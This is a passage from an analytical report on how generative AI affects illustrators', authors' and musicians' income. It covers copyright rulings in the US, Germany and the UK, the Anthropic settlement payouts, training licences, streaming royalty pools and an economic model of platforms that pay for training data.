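The Copyright Office had supported the dilution theory in a report a month earlier, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". The Office warned of harm to markets for works "of the same kind as in their training data", wording broad enough to include covers not yet drawn. It also said that imitating a creator's style can damage her market even when no output resembles a particular work. The report is only advice, however, and the Justice Department has since urged a New York court to reject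 the theory.

| | Substitution | Lost training fee | Market dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Counts | Counts where a market exists or is likely | Counts |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Authors did not allege it | Does not count | Does not count |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Counts, but authors did not show it | Does not count | Counts, but authors did not show it |
| *Ross* appeal, September 2026 | Counts, and the court found it | Counts, and the court found a developing market | Did not arise, as Ross's tool wrote nothing new |

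Creators have better evidence now than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had. The study of the stock-image website is probably the most useful to a court. Sales of pictures made without AI fell there by about 30% relative to the comparison group, and those were sales of existing works, which the fourth factor protects. The studies of Upwork and other freelance platforms measure something closer to lost commissions, but most of the jobs they count would have produced new works, so a developer could argue that these studies are irrelevant.

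A developer can also dispute how much of the harm its copying caused. Suppose its generator reduces the illustrator's £3,000 of licence income by 30%, but one trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures would have reduced it by 25%. The unlicensed copying then accounts for £150 of her £900 loss. If licensed generators become as good as unlicensed ones, that £150 will shrink towards zero, although she will be earning no more than before. Dilution is therefore a strong argument only while developers need unlicensed works to make a generator that competes with her.

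Musicians may find dilution easier to show. Streaming services divide a pool of revenue among the tracks people play, so a generated track can reduce the payment for an existing song even if people play that song as often as before. The RIAA and the music publishers told the *Ross* court that generated music was diverting royalties to "fictional bands", according to Music Business Worldwide. Universal and Sony's case against Suno, which could test the argument, was still pending in September 2026.

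News publishers may also need the market dilution theory, because copyright does not protect facts. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The opinion states that Ross's AI was not generative and only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court "went out of its way" to make this clear, but that copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

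Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences between *Ross* and the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system was not generative, it competed more directly with the copyright owner, and the headnotes were not very creative. The first two differences will help developers argue that *Ross* does not apply to them. The third helps illustrators and composers, because the second fair use factor gives more protection to creative works. Ross lost even though that factor slightly favoured it.

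The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the decision as a warning to the whole industry (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The strongest support for this reading is that the court treated training as one step towards a product, because every generative AI company has argued that training is a separate and transformative use.

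Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a "disservice to fair use" and objects even more strongly to its treatment of merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if the underlying idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection is that a short, accurate statement of a legal rule can be worded in only a few ways. This is a serious argument about headnotes, but it would rarely help the developer of an image generator, because a fox in a raincoat can be drawn in countless ways.

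The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Courts in California, New York and Massachusetts, where many of the generative AI cases are pending, don't have to follow it. A California judge could accept all of the reasoning in *Ross* about a direct competitor and still find that a general-purpose model, which also writes emails and computer code, has a different purpose from a novelist or an illustrator.

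### When the output imitates a creator

A creator can avoid most of these arguments by suing over the output itself. If a publisher generates a cover that copies her drawing, she must show that the cover took protected expression from that particular picture, not just its style, but she does not have to prove harm to the wider market for illustration.

In June 2025, a freelance artist accused Hachette Book Group of using AI to make covers derived from artwork he had created for books by the thriller and romance novelist Sandra Brown (Weld, 2025, *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*). The case comes very close to a lost commission, since Hachette already had his artwork for Brown's books and allegedly generated more instead of paying for it.

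Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed his claims in July 2026 because he had not shown that the new covers were substantially similar to his art. The "for now" suggests that he may be able to amend his complaint. The dismissal does not settle whether Hachette used his pictures in a generator. American law requires both copying and substantial similarity, so a dissimilar cover would not infringe even if he proved that a publisher had uploaded his art.

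Similarity is especially hard to prove for book covers. Thriller covers share many conventions that nobody owns, such as a lone figure or a stormy sky. Publishers also often want one author's books to look alike, and much of that likeness comes from mood, palette and technique, which the law treats as style. The table shows how the rule applies to the illustrator whose fox in a raincoat waits for a train.

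| Cover the publisher generates | Likely claim over the output |
|---|---|
| The same fox in the same pose, with a new background | Strong, because the drawing of the fox is protected |
| The same fox in a new scene | Good, if the fox is distinctive and recognisable |
| A different fox at a station, in similar scratchy ink | Weak, because the idea and style are free |
| A badger on a bicycle, in similar scratchy ink | None |

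A generator makes the last two covers much easier to produce. A publisher that wanted her style without her fox used to have to pay another illustrator skilled enough to imitate it. Under Liang and Lu's proposed test, either cover would infringe if the generator could not have made it without her pictures. Under current law, infringement depends only on how similar the pictures are, so the publisher can rely heavily on her work and owe her nothing.

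Uploading her files to a generator may infringe in another way, because it copies the whole drawing. The publisher could answer that its licence allowed the upload or that the copying was fair use. For most illustrators, a contract clause against such uploads would be easier to rely on than either copyright claim.

Courts have been more receptive to claims that an output repeats a work's content. In October 2025, another New York judge allowed authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs to continue after comparing *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's summary of it. The summary retold the plot and described the characters in detail, and the judge thought a jury could find it substantially similar to the novel. An illustrator can't point to a comparable overlap in invented content if the output shares only a technique with their pictures.

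Visual artists faced the same difficulty when they sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023, Judge William Orrick doubted that their claims over the generator's outputs could succeed unless the outputs were substantially similar to their pictures, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*. He let the artists amend their complaint, and in 2024 he allowed revised claims to proceed, including the argument that the model itself contains copies of their work. That argument doesn't require comparing pictures, but it depends on technical evidence of what the model has stored.

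Some protection for style may come from AI companies. By July 2026, ChatGPT had begun to block direct requests to copy an author's style, according to a report summarised in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). Copyhype suggests that OpenAI may be worried about liability for outputs, separately from training. But a creator cannot enforce such a filter, and the company can remove it at any time. Users may also get around it by describing the style without naming anyone.

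### The German and English rulings

European courts apply fixed exceptions instead of fair use. They do not weigh damage to the market for commissions as one of four factors, so a displaced illustrator gains little by proving it. If she wins in Germany, she can claim a reasonable licence fee for the picture the defendant used, which again is not the fee for the job she lost.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had returned in recognisable form in response to short, simple prompts. In a November 2025 judgment that OpenAI could appeal, a Munich court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics. It found that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyse works, but not lasting copies inside a model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting its argument that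 users had produced them with their prompts.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* mostly in the developer's favour. Getty had accused Stability of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial, along with its copyright claim over outputs. Copyright Alliance reports that Getty, in its closing arguments, attributed this to weak evidence that the infringing acts had taken place in the UK and a lack of knowledgeable witnesses from Stability. The judge therefore did not decide whether training on the photographs would have infringed UK copyright.

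Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the finished model available there. The judge rejected the claim because the model did not store the photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark ruling, over generated pictures that carried versions of its watermark. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

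The two courts had different evidence when they considered whether a model contains its training data. The Munich court saw lyrics that ChatGPT had returned, whereas the London judge had no surviving claim that Stable Diffusion had reproduced particular photographs. Their findings appear to conflict but could both be right, because a model can memorise some works and not others. An illustrator in either country would do best to look for a prompt that makes the model reproduce one of her pictures. If she finds one, the Munich ruling gives her a claim over the model as well as the output, but otherwise neither ruling offers her much.

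Another German court decision, issued against the music generator Suno in July 2026, may have a wider effect. The text was not yet public when Copyhype described the decision from first-hand reports. According to those reports, the court held that Suno's training was not fair use under American law, and that outputs people can retrieve in Germany can infringe copyright there. If the decision is upheld on any appeal, European copyright owners could challenge training done in the United States without waiting for an American court to rule. The holding on outputs would help composers only when an output copies their music, and most generated background tracks probably do not.

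A Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google* to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, after a press publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer repeats protected text. The Court's interpretation binds every national court in the EU, but the questions all concern the use of an article the publisher already owns and do not cover lost commissions.

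## What training deals and royalty pools pay one creator

Courts may take years to settle whether developers can train on unlicensed work, but some creators are already due money from AI companies. A few of these payments are larger than the fee for a book cover, but those go to book authors, usually only once. An illustrator who loses a regular client loses a fee every time that client would have hired her.

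### The Anthropic settlement

The largest documented payments come from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its library of pirated books, after a judge ruled that the training was fair use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) made the deal final on 20 July. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that it had not used either of its two pirate collections to train any commercially released model. The payments therefore compensate for piracy and are a poor guide to the price of a lawful training licence.

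A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror, it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and it was registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration had to come within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. These rules left 482,460 books. A novel published only in London and never registered in the United States earned its author nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded it. Some American authors also received nothing because their publishers had failed to register their books. Macmillan offered to pay its authors the lost award, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

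Claimants also had to either own the right to reproduce the book or earn royalties from that right. An illustrator who licensed a picture for the jacket does neither, so she would not ordinarily qualify. The creator of a picture book could qualify if she owned the copyright in it.

By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. The fund is fixed, so each unclaimed book left slightly more for the others. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That left about $195 more for each claimed book.

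The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, lists the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the award, which implies a total of roughly $3,150. Anthropic must make its final payment to the fund within 30 days of its stock exchange listing, which took place in mid-November.

An author with a trade publisher normally receives half, which is the default on the claim form. Either the author or the publisher can ask for a different split if their contract supports it.

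| Owners of the rights | Each author's first instalment | Each author's total (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One author, self-published or with rights returned | $2,204 | $3,150 |
| One author and a trade publisher | $1,102 | $1,575 |
| Two authors and a trade publisher | $551 | $790 |

Textbooks have no default split, so an author's share depends on the contract with the publisher. If the two cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides. Nobody can appeal his decisions, and the contracts the two sides send him stay confidential, so other authors will learn little about how publishers divide such money.

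The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for every book, but publishers own rights in many more books than any author does. In *Anthropic Settlement Update*, Strauss (2026) calculated that Bloomsbury's half of the payments for 14,087 titles would come to about $21 million. An author with one of those titles would get half of one payment. Bloomsbury may well have paid for editing and promotion on all its titles, but the comparison helps explain why some authors resented the split.

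In the settlement, authors gave up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025. To get more money, they would have to bring and win a new case over Claude's outputs or Anthropic's later conduct.

### Book licences with a stated price

In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors a training licence at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. The Bookseller reported that the licence covers a limited number of older titles and lasts three years, so the author's $2,500 is about $833 a year.

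HarperCollins asked each author for permission and left out any who declined. It also passed the money on to authors without counting it against unearned advances. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, HarperCollins sent the offer to thousands of authors. If 1,000 accepted, the developer would owe $5 million.

The Guild welcomed the request for permission but objected to the split. It argued that ordinary trade contracts leave AI rights with the author, and that a publisher selling those rights for her should take little more than an agent's fee, typically 15%. If HarperCollins had kept 15%, the author would have received $4,250. HarperCollins provided the files and negotiated the licence, which justifies some payment, but it is harder to see why that work was worth as much as writing the book.

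The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, still found the price fairly attractive. She told Publishers Weekly (2024) that some authors might have ten titles with HarperCollins, which would bring them $25,000. She also said HarperCollins regarded the deal as a one-off, not a precedent.

The licence limits what users can extract from the model to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book. This makes the model less likely to replace the licensed book, but users can still generate a competing book on the same subject.

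### Picture libraries and record labels

Picture libraries come closest to paying illustrators and photographers directly for training. Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund in 2022 and divides it according to how many works each person supplied. Adobe paid Adobe Stock contributors its first Firefly bonus in 2023, based on both the number of works they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. Neither company announced a fixed price per picture.

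A contributor's payment therefore depends heavily on the size of her portfolio. If a library pays one cent a picture, an illustrator with 2,000 pictures gets $20. To match the £650 (about $860) jacket fee from the earlier example, she would need 86,000 pictures, or 860 if the library paid $1 each. The payments can recur, but the library sets the formula and decides when to pay. An illustrator who works only on commission and has never uploaded anything gets nothing from either company.

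Record labels have made larger deals, but their terms are mostly secret. Universal settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. The companies described these as licensing partnerships and did not disclose the sums. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether the generators used their voices and compositions.

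A performer's share depends on her contract with the label. If a label receives $20 million and divides a quarter of it equally among 10,000 performers, each gets $500. A label that treats the money as an ordinary royalty can keep the $500 of any performer who has not yet earned back her advance. The composer of the BBC1 documentary music in the earlier example may have no record contract, in which case these deals pay him nothing.

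### Collective licences in Germany, Sweden and the UK

Collecting societies could pay people whom private deals leave out. Serena Dederding, of the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), told a parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators cannot yet reach the market.

Germany's GEMA has the clearest price. It says its licence for generative AI would give music creators 30% of a provider's net income, with a minimum royalty in case the provider earns little. In *AI and music*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, GEMA rejects a single payment for training data as far too small relative to the revenue a generator can earn.

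GEMA has more than 100,000 members, including music publishers. A generator with €10 million in net income would owe €3 million, or €30 per member before costs. A composer would need about 45 such payments to match the £1,170 (roughly €1,350) documentary fee. For one year's licence money to match that fee, generators would need a combined net income of about €450 million. These estimates leave out the foreign composers whom GEMA also represents and would have to pay.

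GEMA has had difficulty getting AI music companies to sign licences. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says Suno did not respond to repeated licensing requests, so GEMA sued. In July 2026 a Munich court barred Suno from copying or training on certain songs without permission and ordered it to disclose related profits. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, says the judgment is not final and the court has not yet decided any damages. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", so a composer of background music can't yet expect a payment from it.

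GEMA has had more success with PLAI, a smaller product that licenses a collection of recordings for AI training. The law firm SZA (2026) advised the first customer, Klangio, whose software turns recordings into musical notation. Interspace Music's *GEMA Launches Copyright-Cleared Music Dataset for AI Training* puts Klangio's collection at about 178,000 recordings. Even at an assumed €10 a recording, the licence would raise about €1.78 million, or less than €18 for each GEMA member. GEMA says that buying the collection does not settle what the provider of a music generator owes.

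Sweden's collecting society, Stim, launched its own licence in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Stim told Euronews (2025) that AI companies would pay licence fees and a share of revenue, and that creators would also receive "upfront value" for training. A creator's income is supposed to rise with demand for the service.

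Stim's licence relies on Sureel's software to decide who gets paid. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, the software traces each output to the human works that influenced it. That could avoid crudely dividing royalties by number of works, if the measurements are accurate on large models, but a composer whose share was zero would find the result hard to check. In May 2026, Stim's members voted to create a separate category of rights for AI, which Stim (2026) says will give them more choice and control over this use of their music.

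An AI licence would have to be large compared with Stim's ordinary payouts for members to notice it. Stim's *Annual report 2025* lists payouts of 2,658 million kronor and 113,181 members, an average of about 23,500 kronor per member. A typical member receives less, because a few successful songwriters earn most of the money and some of it goes abroad. If AI licences added 5% to total payouts, the average would rise by about 1,170 kronor, or roughly £90.

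In the UK, CLA has been working with the societies that represent authors and publishers to develop a training licence for published text. It would cover training, fine-tuning and systems that look up documents while answering a question. The plan covers only text, so it would not pay an illustrator for her pictures.

### How many payments equal one cover

The table compares the main sources of training money.

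| Source | Total | Payment to one creator | Does it recur? | Who decides the split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | $1.5 billion | About $1,575 a book, with a trade publisher | No | Author and publisher, with half each as the default |
| HarperCollins licence | Undisclosed | $2,500 a book | Only if the developer renews after three years | HarperCollins, in its offer |
| Picture libraries' funds | Undisclosed | Varies with the contributor's pictures | Yes, at the library's discretion | The library |
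| Labels' deals with Udio and Suno | Undisclosed | Depends on the artist's contract | Undisclosed | The label, within its contracts |
| GEMA's generative AI licence | 30% of net income, with a minimum | Depends on which companies sign | Yes, while the service earns money | GEMA |
| Stim's licence | Fees and a share of revenue | Depends on which companies sign | Yes, while the service earns money | Stim, using Sureel's measurements |

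An author's half of the Anthropic award is 1.8 times one jacket fee of $860, and the HarperCollins payment is 2.9 times that fee. But a book can take years to write, much longer than a cover normally takes.

The illustrator in the earlier example earned £6,500 from ten covers and lost 30% of that work to generators, which costs her £1,950 (about $2,580) a year. If she were paid as much for training as these authors received for one book, the Anthropic sum would cover 61% of her loss in the first year and nothing afterwards. The HarperCollins sum would cover about a third of her loss for three years. She would need to license three works at that price to break even over those years, and no developer has publicly offered an illustrator anything close to $2,500 for one picture.

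### Dividing a streaming pool

Musicians can lose money to generated work in a second way. Most streaming services put a share of their revenue into a royalty pool and divide it pro rata, meaning in proportion to plays:

payment to a track = pool × (plays of that track ÷ total plays)

If a pool of £1 million covers 100 million plays, each play earns 1p, and a composer whose music has a million plays receives £10,000. (In practice, the money would pass through labels, publishers and societies first.) If generated tracks add five million plays, the service divides the same £1 million by 105 million, so each play earns about 0.952p and the composer receives £9,524. Her income falls by 4.8%, although her audience has not changed. In general, if generated tracks add a fraction *g* to total plays, everyone else's payment falls by *g*/(1 + *g*).

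If listeners play generated tracks instead of human ones, total plays stay at 100 million and each still earns 1p, but human musicians as a group lose five million plays and £50,000. Musicians who make background music, such as quiet piano for studying, will probably lose more than singers with devoted fans, because their listeners may not care who wrote it.

Both calculations assume a fixed pool. If generated tracks attracted enough new subscribers to raise revenue by 5%, the composer in the first case would again receive £10,000.

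The formula also rewards fake listening. Somebody can upload tracks, program bots to play them and collect the royalties. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that the pool is finite, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for artists, labels and publishers. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but 100 plays each of 10,000 songs might not. Generators make it cheap to produce that many songs, which is why the law firm Venable (2026) considers the change in incentives a bigger danger than the number of tracks.

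A different formula would make this kind of fraud much less profitable. Under a user-centric system, which SoundCloud introduced for some artists in 2021, the service divides each subscriber's money only among the tracks that person played. Suppose two accounts each contribute £10. On one, a listener plays 100 songs by human musicians, and on the other, a bot plays 900 generated tracks. The musicians would get £2 of the £20 under a pro-rata system and £10 under a user-centric one. The bot's owner could recover at most what the account had contributed, unless the bot was using somebody else's account.

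### What Deezer's figures show

Deezer publishes the most detailed data on generated music. In April 2025 it estimated that it received about 20,000 generated tracks a day, or 18% of uploads. A year later the figure was about 75,000, or 44%, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. But generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged about 85% of those plays to be fraudulent.

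Fraud is much less common elsewhere in Deezer's catalogue. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026) puts the rate at 8% of all plays in 2025. Deezer removes fraudulent plays from the royalty pool (Mixmag, 2026). It uses a separate tool to label generated tracks, which can still earn royalties if they have real listeners.

The table estimates how this affects the income of a composer who would earn £10,000 if there were no generated tracks. It assumes that all the generated plays are additional and ignores other kinds of fraud.

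| Generated tracks' share of all plays | Composer's loss if Deezer paid for every play | Composer's loss after Deezer removes 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100 | £15 |
| 3% | £300 | £46 |

These losses are far smaller than one might expect from the 44% share of uploads, because most of the new tracks have almost no listeners and a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool. Filtering also greatly reduces the losses, so a composer may lose more on a service that checks less carefully.

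The estimates could still be too low. Deezer can remove only the fraud it detects, and it counts only fully generated tracks, so it may miss a song with a generated backing and a human singer. The data also come from one company.

Listeners do not seem to want more AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes research by the music data company Luminate, which found that interest in AI music fell between May and November as some people's views changed from positive to negative. About a third of those surveyed were indifferent. The decline helps musicians who have fans, but the indifference is little comfort to people who write background music for work.

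### Generated music on television

Audience demand matters less for television music because the producer chooses it. The royalty then depends on the collecting society's rules. In October 2025, the North American societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN announced that they would accept works that combine generated material with human authorship, but they do not accept wholly generated works. A composer who writes a melody and generates the accompaniment can therefore register the piece, but a producer cannot register music made only from a prompt.

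The boundary affects how much a creator is paid. In the earlier example, ten minutes of documentary music earned £692 from an evening broadcast. If a society pays in full for any piece with a qualifying human contribution, somebody who adds a short tune to a generated track gets £692. If it pays only for the human share and estimates that share at half, they get £346. The second method is fairer to composers who write everything themselves, but the society would have to estimate the human share of thousands of pieces, usually from the composer's own description.

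Some people will also register wholly generated music as their own. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 weighted minutes for which the channel pays £1 million a year are replaced by generated music.

| What happens to the generated minutes | Broadcaster pays | Human composers receive | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society excludes them and the fee stays the same | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £55.56 |
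| Somebody falsely registers them | £1,000,000 | £900,000 | £50 |
| Society excludes them and the broadcaster negotiates 10% off | £900,000 | £900,000 | £50 |

The broadcaster saves nothing on royalties in the first two cases, but in the third it saves £100,000 at the composers' expense. It can also save on fees if it makes the programme itself. Generating the documentary's ten minutes of music costs £1,150 less than commissioning it, so 100 such programmes would save £115,000.

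A general channel can't easily drop its music licence, because its films, advertisements and repeats contain music by thousands of composers. Local television stations in the United States, however, can choose a "per-program" licence, under which they pay only for programmes that contain the society's music. A programme with only generated music could be exempt from the fee, but a single commissioned theme tune would make the fee apply. A station on such a licence therefore has a reason to replace all the music in a programme or none of it.

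### Forecasts for 2028

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has repeated forecasts that by 2028 music creators could lose 24% of their income to generated work and people in the audiovisual sector 21%, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds*. A composer who earns £20,000 a year would lose £4,800 if their income fell by 24%.

The percentages match forecasts in a 2024 study that CISAC commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. PMP Strategy assumed that the rules on AI would not change, and that by 2028 generated music would take about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of music library revenue. CISAC's members want payment from AI companies, so it has an interest in showing a large loss.

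The streaming assumption looks too high given Deezer's data. In April 2026, after filtering, generated tracks accounted for less than 0.5% of the plays that earned money on Deezer. That share would have to grow about fortyfold in two years to reach 20%. It could grow that much if listeners became less resistant to generated tracks or if services promoted them to reduce royalty bills, but Deezer's data show no sign that this growth has begun.

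The library assumption is easier to believe, because a generator offers producers much the same advantages as a music library. But no one has published a count of library sales that could be used to test the 60% figure. If both assumptions came true and human composers lost exactly those shares, a composer earning £10,000 from streaming and £10,000 from libraries would lose £8,000, or 40% of her income, while one with only streaming income would lose 20%. Composers who write functional music would then lose much more than the 24% average.

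CISAC also projects that generated music could be worth about $17 billion a year by 2028. If all of that were net income and every provider accepted GEMA's 30% rate, music creators and publishers would receive $5.1 billion a year. A 24% fall in Stim's payouts would cost its members 638 million kronor a year. A licence at 30% would replace that only if AI companies earned about 2.1 billion kronor of net income from Stim's music, which is more than two-thirds of everything Stim collected in 2025.

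## Whether paying for training data keeps commissions alive

A training payment does not depend on anyone hiring the creator who receives it. If a developer pays a royalty on an illustrator's old covers, she gets the same amount whether a publisher commissions its next cover from her or generates it. The royalty replaces some of her income but gives the publisher no reason to hire her. In some markets it may reduce her sales. Luo and colleagues' model of a platform with two creators, discussed earlier, shows how a company that pays creators for their data can afford to let those creators' sales disappear.

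### How payment can increase displacement

The model describes a picture library that also sells access to an image generator trained on its contributors' pictures, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. There are two contributors, one better than the other. Customers' tastes lie along a line from 0, which is the weaker creator's style, to 1, which is the stronger creator's. A customer at point x values the three products like this:

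| Product | Value to the customer |
|---|---|
| Weaker creator's picture | U_L = q_L − P − x |
| Stronger creator's picture | U_H = q_H − P − (1 − x) |
| Generated picture | U_AI = q_AI − P_AI − κ |

In each line, q is the quality of the product. The library sets one price, P, for both creators' pictures and another, P_AI, for generated ones. A creator's picture loses value the further its style is from the customer's taste. A generated picture can match any taste, but the customer has to put effort κ into prompting. Customers choose the option worth most to them, and buy nothing if all three values are negative.

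The generator's quality depends on whose pictures the library can use:

q_AI = q_base + ½q_H + ½q_L

Here q_base is the quality before training on the library's pictures. If a creator leaves, her half-share drops out of the equation and prompting becomes harder for customers whose tastes are far from the remaining creator's style. If both creators stay, the basic version of the model sets κ to zero.

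A creator's income, V, depends on the share of customers who buy her pictures (D), the share who buy generated ones (D_AI) and the fraction of revenue that the library passes on (α):

- Without payment for training: V = α × D × P
- With payment for training: V = α × (D × P + ½ × D_AI × P_AI)

The ½ is there because the two creators split the generator money equally. Each creator also has a cost of staying on the site, equal to her quality times a cost factor, φ.

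If the library doesn't pay for training data, a creator who sells no pictures earns nothing, so she leaves and takes her data with her. The library therefore has to keep the price of creators' pictures low enough for the weaker creator to sell some. Once the library pays for training, the weaker creator's share of the generator's revenue covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The library can then raise the price of creators' pictures until nobody buys hers, sell generated pictures to her former customers for more than she charged, and still keep her data.

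### A worked example

Suppose the creators' qualities are 0.4 and 0.8, the generator's base quality is 0, the library passes on half its revenue, and the cost factor is 0.0375. Sales in the table are shares of all customers.

| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Price of a generated picture | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 0.1 | 0 |
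| Stronger creator's sales | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Generated sales | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Stronger creator's income before costs | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| Library's profit | 0.33 | 0.305 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Customers switch to the generator because creators' pictures now cost more than twice as much. The generator's quality, 0.6, and its price are the same in both columns.

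Without payment for training data, the weaker creator earns 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, which exactly covers her cost of 0.0375 × 0.4. If the library raised the price to 0.31, her sales would fall to 0.09 and her income to about 0.014, and she would leave. The library would then have only the stronger creator's pictures to train on and could no longer sell both those pictures and generated ones. Its profit would drop from 0.33 to 0.08 at most, so it keeps the price at 0.3.

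With payment, she sells nothing and earns 0.5 × ½ × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135, nine times as much as before. Customers lose almost all their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay. The library charges exactly what a generated picture is worth to them, so only those who buy from a creator get any surplus, and their share falls from 60% to 10%. Everyone's combined gains, minus the creators' costs, still rise from 0.505 to 0.57 because more customers get a picture that matches their taste. The library is slightly worse off, so it would pay for training only if the law required it.

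Two conditions ensure that both creators in the example were selling pictures before the generator arrived. The stronger creator's quality must be less than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times the weaker creator's, and here it is twice as high. The cost factor must be no higher than α(3q_L − q_H)(q_H + q_L) ÷ 16q_L. With these figures the limit is 0.0375, and the example's cost factor is only just within it.

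That choice makes unpaid training look unusually good for creators. At the limit, the weaker creator was only breaking even before the generator arrived, so the library can't take any of her sales without losing her, and all the generated sales go to people who previously bought nothing. With unpaid training, the library preserves only as many of her sales as it needs to keep her. If her costs were half as high, it could raise its prices and let her sales fall from 0.1 to about 0.04.

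Better generators widen the gap between the paid and unpaid versions. If the base quality rises to 0.2, the stronger creator also sells nothing in the paid version, and both creators earn 0.2, all of it from data. In the unpaid version, their sales and incomes don't change. Harder prompting has the opposite effect. Once the effort exceeds about 0.48, or four-fifths of the generated picture's value, the weaker creator sells again even if the library pays for training. A book cover with a specific idea and several rounds of changes might take that much effort today, but probably less with each new generator.

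### How far the model applies to commissions

Luo and colleagues' result depends on one company setting the price of both the human work and the generated work. Picture libraries do this, but an illustrator agrees her fee for a book cover with the publisher, not with a model developer. The publisher compares her fee with the price of a subscription, and paying for training data might add only a few pounds to the subscription, as the earlier example showed.

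The library must also lose something when a creator leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to its existing pictures has less reason to protect creators' sales. General-purpose models have already been trained, and an illustrator who closes her website does not remove her pictures from them. One departure ruins the generator's business in Luo and colleagues' model, but it would barely affect a developer with pictures from millions of people.

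Most illustrators therefore have no such protection to lose, and the model gives them little reason to refuse payment. But it shows that a rise in creators' income is poor evidence that they are still getting work. A government that counted only royalties would judge the paid column of the table a success.

### Whether creators really leave

Some creators withdraw work when a site uses it for AI. In 2020 Unsplash, a free stock-photography site, released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Christian Peukert, the economist who proposed the statutory licence described earlier, and four colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the collection with similar photographers whose pictures were not. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that photographers in the collection later uploaded about 40% fewer new images and were more likely to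 leave the site. The drop grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available.

Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors. Photographers in the collection were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on their pictures. The researchers did not ask why, so it is unclear whether the money or the bar on training attracted them. Most photographers give up little income by leaving a free site, but leaving would be harder for an illustrator who lives on picture sales.

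The damage to Unsplash's collection was modest. Over three years, the variety of new images fell by around 4% and repetition rose by 2.5%. A company that wanted pictures for training might well accept that loss rather than pay every contributor.

DeviantArt, a large website where artists show and sell their work, provoked a similar reaction in November 2022 when it launched an image generator called DreamUp and included its artists' pictures in the training data by default. It reversed that default two days later after protests. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared digital artists with craft artists, who make things such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork, and left out anyone who used AI. The digital artists published 21% fewer works on the site relative to the craft artists.

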